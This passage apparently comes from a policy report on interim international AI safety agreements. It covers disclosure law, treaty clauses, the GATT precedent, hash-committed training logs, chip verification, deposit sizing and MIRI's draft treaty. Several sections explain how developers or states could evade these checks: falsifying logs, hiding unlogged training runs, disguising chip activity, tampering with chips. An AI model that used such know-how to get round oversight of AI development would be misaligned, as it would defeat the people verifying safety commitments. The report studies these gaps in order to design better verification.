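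The FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Under an order finalised in 2012, Facebook paid no fine but had to accept regular outside audits of its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC had turned a public assurance into a duty with outside checks and a penalty, but the payment came seven years after the order, and the audits did not prevent the later violations. Such an order would be most useful for an AI developer if the FTC imposed it before a dangerous failure.

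### Whether these laws reward silence

A company that can be sued over its safety promises may decide to make none. FindLaw's *California's “Creeping Commercial Speech”*, a lawyer's article on the Nike ruling, objects that a plaintiff who had suffered no damage could use the ruling to suppress a company's defence of its own conduct. An AI developer that explained its tests in detail would give prosecutors more statements to check than a rival that ran no tests and said nothing.

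Nike's reaction supports this concern. The company cited the case in deciding not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, and it did not publish another until 2005. The California Supreme Court had expected companies to keep speaking because accurate statements help them sell products. Nike still had that incentive, but it apparently decided that a detailed report was not worth the legal risk.

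The objection is weaker against lawsuits that do not depend on statements. A silent developer whose agents attacked other companies could still face a nuisance claim or a claim from the victims. Silence would protect it only from deception claims. The developer might also lose business, since a bank or government department may refuse to buy a model from a company that will not explain how it controls its systems.

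SB 53 addresses the objection more directly for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and follow it, so they can no longer avoid liability by saying nothing. Smaller developers of frontier models do not have to publish a framework, but they must release a basic report on each new model and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers who must publish their safety frameworks can still benefit from promising little. One developer could commit to having three outside teams test each model for a month, while another commits to "consider external testing where appropriate". Both might satisfy the duty to describe their approach. If each then arranged a single two-week test, only the first would have broken its framework. That developer could lower its standard for the next model, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

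## Design options for interim safety agreements

Negotiators can close most of the gaps in an interim safety agreement by adding clauses, but each clause gives some governments or companies a reason not to sign.

| Gap | Option | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to act yet | Name who does each task, with a default rule where the text is silent | Longer negotiations | The named party may lack the legal power to act |
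| The terms do not bind before ratification | Apply selected articles provisionally | Some duties begin before parliament votes | It weakens parliament's control |
| Nobody receives reports or asks questions | Set up a preparatory body at signature | Staff and equipment for a treaty that may never start | It can ask but not compel |
| The promise can lapse unnoticed or drag on | Add an expiry date, a trigger for binding rules and a notice period | Repeated negotiations | A party can simply wait for the deadline |
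| Nobody can check yet | Keep records that inspectors can test later | Secure storage for years | False records survive as well as true ones |
| A breach costs nothing | Take a financial deposit | Money that companies cannot use elsewhere | Someone must decide whether a breach occurred |

### Who acts, and what applies when the text is silent

In the hypothetical case, Arden's treaty requires governments to make developers test their models, but no official in Arden is responsible for this until Arden ratifies the treaty. An interim annex could assign that responsibility. Lumen would run the test, the technology ministry would ask for the result, and a named official would warn Brook if the model proved dangerous.

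The ministry may have no power to order a test before parliament passes a law, so the annex should give it only tasks it can already do, such as asking Lumen for the result and publishing the answer.

No list of tasks will cover everything. Lumen might upgrade an old model instead of releasing a new one, and the annex might not mention upgrades. A default rule could delay the upgrade until the ministry decides whether it needs a test. Another could make a developer's home state responsible for any task the text leaves unassigned. Strict defaults will sometimes hold up harmless products, and they give officials power over questions the negotiators never discussed.

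Several defaults of this kind appear in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a global halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the framework rules in California's SB 53. An unauthorised run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could not excuse it as work on a translation tool. A broken AI chip would also count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

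### Someone to answer to before entry into force

A provisional-application clause can make some of a treaty's duties binding from signature. The clause should list the articles it covers, to avoid a dispute like the one over Yukos. Good candidates are duties that are easy to perform but hard to make up for later if neglected, such as keeping records and reporting incidents. To protect parliament's role, the clause could lapse if parliament has not voted within, say, 18 months.

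States also need a body to receive those reports. The signatories of an AI treaty could set up a preparatory commission, as the signatories of the nuclear test ban treaty did. The commission's staff could train inspectors and test equipment while parliaments were still debating ratification.

A single government could start this work even earlier. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that if the United States brought the most advanced AI development under direct government control, the project should include a unit to develop ways of verifying future agreements. The unit could begin without waiting for China, but Chinese officials might refuse to rely on equipment that Americans had designed.

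In *Part III* of a series on devices that would monitor AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how to overcome distrust between rival countries. The countries could design a device together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both methods take time, so Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology.

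The objection to a preparatory body is that it may make a stalled treaty appear to be progressing, since governments can point to its budget and exercises for decades without ratifying the treaty. Requiring the body to publish an annual list of the states holding up entry into force would make this a little more embarrassing, but it would not force them to ratify.

### Expiry, conversion and notice

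An expiry date forces the parties to decide whether they still want an agreement. AI agreements especially need one because a fixed limit on training computation weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have taken 27 times as much computation.

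An interim agreement could expire before its replacement is ready, so it matters what happens if the parties deadlock. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore undo an emergency measure by doing nothing. If the change instead stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, neither could end it alone, but one official could impose a lasting rule that a great power opposed.

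A conversion trigger turns an interim promise into a binding rule when a stated event occurs. The clause that determines when the 2023 White House commitments end is too vague to serve as a model. A better trigger specifies an event that outsiders can observe and a body that certifies it. For example, a limit on training could become binding 90 days after the preparatory body certified that its inspectors had found nine out of ten secret training runs in a trial. A state that disliked the limit might try to make the trial fail, so the body should be able to certify the result by majority vote.

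Notice before resuming a restricted activity gives other parties time to respond. In 1961 the Soviet Union gave only two days' notice before resuming nuclear testing. MIRI's draft agreement requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, the departing state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued building weapons despite sanctions.

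### The trade agreement that stayed provisional for 47 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) shows how long an interim arrangement can last. In 1947, 23 governments agreed to cut tariffs and wanted the cuts to take effect while they finished the charter of the International Trade Organization. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application, which the WTO has published. From 1 January 1948 they fully applied Parts I and III of the GATT, which contained the tariff cuts and the procedures. They applied Part II, which contained most of the other trade rules, only to the extent "not inconsistent with existing legislation".

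The US Congress never approved the charter, and the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950. The GATT could enter into force definitively only if governments with 85% of its members' trade accepted it, which they never did. *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), GATT's official edition, states in its preface that the agreement "came into force on 1 January 1948" and, in the copy on the WTO's website, that all its members apply it "provisionally". By the end of 1994, the GATT had 128 members, and they had completed eight rounds of negotiations.

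The exception for existing laws made it easy to join the GATT, but it lasted as long as the provisional arrangement did. For about three decades, the United States could put extra duties on most subsidised imports without showing that they harmed an American industry, because its law was older than the GATT. Another American law denied full copyright to many books by American authors unless they were printed in the United States or Canada. Congress had set a date for this law to expire, then extended it in 1982. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the exception did not cover the extension, so a government that had begun to give up an old law could not go back to it.

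The World Trade Organization took over in 1995. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (OAS) kept the GATT's rules but excluded the protocol and the exception for existing legislation. But the United States obtained a separate clause for its old law reserving domestic shipping for American-built vessels.

Negotiators of a safety agreement could use the same kind of exception to attract signatures, but they should give each exempted law its own expiry date. Provisional safety rules may not hold up as well as provisional trade rules did. Governments could leave the GATT on 60 days' notice, but few did, because their exporters benefited from it every day. Importers also notice a higher tariff at once and can complain, whereas a skipped safety test may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

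### Records that an inspector can check later

Developers can start keeping evidence before any inspector has the right to see it. To stop them from rewriting that evidence later, an agreement could require them to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. For Lumen, this would work as follows:

1. During a training run, Lumen's systems log the code, the data, the chips in use and the results of safety tests.
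2. At the end, Lumen runs the log through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the log would produce a completely different hash.
3. Lumen publishes the hash that day in a public register that it cannot edit. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the hash, so Lumen's secrets remain safe.
4. Lumen stores the log.
5. Two years later, Arden ratifies the treaty and an inspector asks for the log. She calculates its hash herself and compares it with the one in the register.

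If the hashes match, Lumen has not changed the log since it published the hash, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash. If they differ, the log is not the file whose hash Lumen published, though a damaged disk could have caused the difference.

The log can match its hash and still be false or incomplete. Lumen could have written "passed" next to a test it never ran, or trained another model without logging it. It could also register hashes of two versions of the log and later reveal the more flattering one, so the register should accept only one hash for each run. If Lumen claimed to have lost the log, the inspector would learn nothing, which is a good reason to treat a missing log as a breach by default.

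Spot checks can expose some false entries. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system in which a developer divides a training run into intervals and publishes fingerprints of the evidence for each. The checkers examine intervals drawn at random after the run ends, so the developer cannot prepare those and neglect the rest. If Lumen falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals and the checkers examined 20, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false interval. If Lumen falsified only one, the chance would be 2%. The system assumes that most of the checkers are honest, and it does not keep the developer's data private during a dispute.

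*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of every training step, which verifiers could later challenge. A simple version would be far too long and slow to check, so the proposal uses compact fingerprints of the model and its data. These would let a verifier link a saved copy of the model to a particular point in its training.

Neither method can detect a run that the developer never recorded. To detect one, inspectors can compare the log with the total time the chips were available. If Lumen owns 10,000 chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 6.5 million, 700,000 are unexplained. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so a gap of less than 10% could conceal a training run that MIRI's draft would ban. The comparison works only if inspectors know how many chips Lumen has.

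### What inspectors could use now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers six ways to check large-scale AI development. Three depend on people and would need relatively little preparation: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. The other three depend on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to the chips, and states could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress.

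Physical inspections are also possible immediately if a government allows them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show whether any left. They think that most of the other methods they examined need years of research. This table combines the findings of both papers:

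| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Usable now, with access | Inspectors may not know about every site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Largely usable now | Staff may be loyal to the project or lie well |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes | Developers may learn to train models over slow connections |
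| Repeating part of a declared training run | Needs more development | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats it |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Need more development | Developers may disguise what the chips are doing |
| Security features inside chips | Need more development | A state with the chips in its hands may tamper with them |

Slow connections are useful because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside. These chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run.

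Technical methods have improved since then, but not enough to rely on. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described a substantial though narrowing gap between the security features that cloud companies sell and ones that could withstand a hostile state. It found no prototype of a system that would require several countries to approve a training run before it could start.

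For the next few years, an interim agreement has to rely mainly on visits, interviews and intelligence. These are better at finding large projects than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 advanced chips, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

### How large a deposit would have to be

A company could pay a deposit when it makes a promise and lose the money if it breaks it. The deposit deters a breach if the company expects to lose more than it gains. If *p* is the probability of detection, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain from a breach, this means:

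*p* × *D* > *G*, or *D* > *G* / *p*

Suppose Lumen would gain $500 million by skipping a test and releasing its model early, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out. To deter this, the deposit must exceed $500 million divided by 0.2, or $2.5 billion. At the same chance of detection, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $200,000.

Better inspections are often cheaper than larger deposits, because doubling the chance of detection halves the deposit needed. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand monitoring devices after manufacture, which would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If inspectors had the same chance of catching Lumen, a deposit of about $800 million would be enough.

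The formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent company. If they wrongly found a breach 5% of the time, Lumen would risk its deposit even when it kept its promise. Cheating would then raise its chance of losing the deposit by only 15 percentage points, so the deposit would have to exceed $500 million divided by 0.15, or about $3.3 billion. An honest company would expect to lose about $167 million through false accusations, which might be reason enough not to join.

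It also omits the cost of tying up the money. At 5% interest, a $2.5 billion deposit costs $125 million a year unless the account pays interest. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one, so deposits might protect the biggest developers from competition. Other omissions mean the deposit could be smaller, because a company that would lose customers or face lawsuits after a breach needs less to deter it.

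The formula's most serious omission is the harm to other people. It bases the deposit on what Lumen gains, not on what the hospitals in Brook lose, so the money might cover only a fraction of the damage. The formula also fails if the possible gain is enormous. A company that expected to gain $50 billion from a breach would have to deposit $250 billion, and one that hoped to dominate the whole industry might not be deterred by any sum it could raise.

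A deposit is easier to collect than a court award. The holder can pay it out directly, whereas the Yukos shareholders have had to search the world for assets to collect what they were awarded. Public funders have a similar advantage when they can withhold a grant. A deposit would make a promise enforceable, which is the last of the four standards in the foreign-investment test, but an independent body would still have to establish a breach.

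Governments are unlikely to deposit billions of dollars with each other, but they could put their computing power at risk. Scher and colleagues mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or moving important AI equipment to third countries that could confiscate it. They left both ideas out of their draft in favour of milder measures. A switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and a government might use it during an unrelated crisis.

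### What the draft treaties require before verification works

The draft treaties draw mostly on arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's draft draws on the same treaties but specifies in much more detail what should happen while inspectors cannot yet see everything.

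Its main rule is that chips must be off if nobody can verify what they are doing. If the technical body decided its methods could not rule out banned work, the owner would have to switch the equipment off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Factories would also have to stop making AI chips wherever inspectors could not track them. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

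MIRI's draft reverses the usual arrangement, seen in the White House Accord, in which a company can keep developing AI while outsiders have no way to check its controls. Under the draft, work stops if verification fails, so developers would have a strong reason to help inspectors find better methods. Stopping would be very expensive. At the draft's prices, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips contains more than $3 billion worth of them, and all of them might sit idle while engineers worked out how to monitor them.

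Other proposals ask for less at first:

| Proposal | Before verification works | Once verification works |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's full draft | Chips that inspectors cannot verify stay off | Owners can use chips for permitted work |
| MIRI's staged path | Pledges, exchanges of information and trials of inspection methods | The full draft takes effect |
| Aarne and Petrie's monitoring devices | An interim standard using existing technology | A permanent standard that rival countries trust |

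MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the staged path as one way for governments to work towards the full draft. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would wait until later to negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a warning channel, similar to one of these steps, but neither published list included a promise not to attack infrastructure with AI.

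MIRI's full draft contains no article on entry into force, so it does not specify how many states must ratify it for it to take effect or what they owe each other until then. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges limited expertise in international law and expects governments to negotiate the final text.

The omission could do real damage because, under the draft, a model trained before entry into force remains legal, and its owner may train it further by up to 10²³ operations. A government that had signed but not ratified would therefore have a reason to train the largest model it could before the ban began. It is uncertain, as with any other treaty, whether this would breach the interim obligation under Article 18. Applying the training limits provisionally from signature would be simpler. The negotiators could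 also backdate the cut-off to the day the talks began, to remove the incentive to rush.

Another interim period would start when the agreement entered into force. States would have 120 days to register their groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, and move them to monitored sites. The training ban would already apply, but inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were. Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative in which the largest data centres would have 10 days and the next largest another 30. Inspectors could then start with the most dangerous sites, but owners of smaller groups of chips would have more time to hide them.

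### Whether strict terms keep states from signing

Strict interim terms give governments a reason to stay out of a treaty, which protects nobody if no government joins. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters said the ideal treaty would prevent the danger, be verifiable and cost little, and conceded that theirs would not fully achieve this.

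The GATT and the nuclear accident convention both support the objection. The GATT's exception for existing laws let governments join without changing those laws, and its membership grew for decades. The nuclear accident convention let states opt out of binding dispute settlement, and it entered into force within weeks.

However, leniency has a drawback when one country's restraint is useful only if its rivals do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If lenient terms let China sign and continue development, the United States would have little reason to stop, however many other countries had signed. They expect voluntary chip registration to fail for this reason, since each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

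Negotiators can make strict terms more attractive by attaching benefits to them. Under MIRI's draft, members could buy AI chips from each other but would normally refuse to sell them to other countries. This would put strong pressure to join on small countries that import their chips, but less on China, which already makes some of its own and whose signature the treaty needs most.

The objection is strongest against terms that are expensive from the first day, such as switching off data centres, and much weaker against record-keeping, because a government that later decides not to ratify has lost only the cost of storage. If developers do not log and hash a training run at the time, inspectors cannrecover the evidence later. It therefore makes sense to require records and incident reports from signature, with no exceptions, and to phase in limits on training as inspectors become able to check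 them. However, dangerous training could then continue legally during the interim, which anyone who shares MIRI's view of the risk would find unacceptable.
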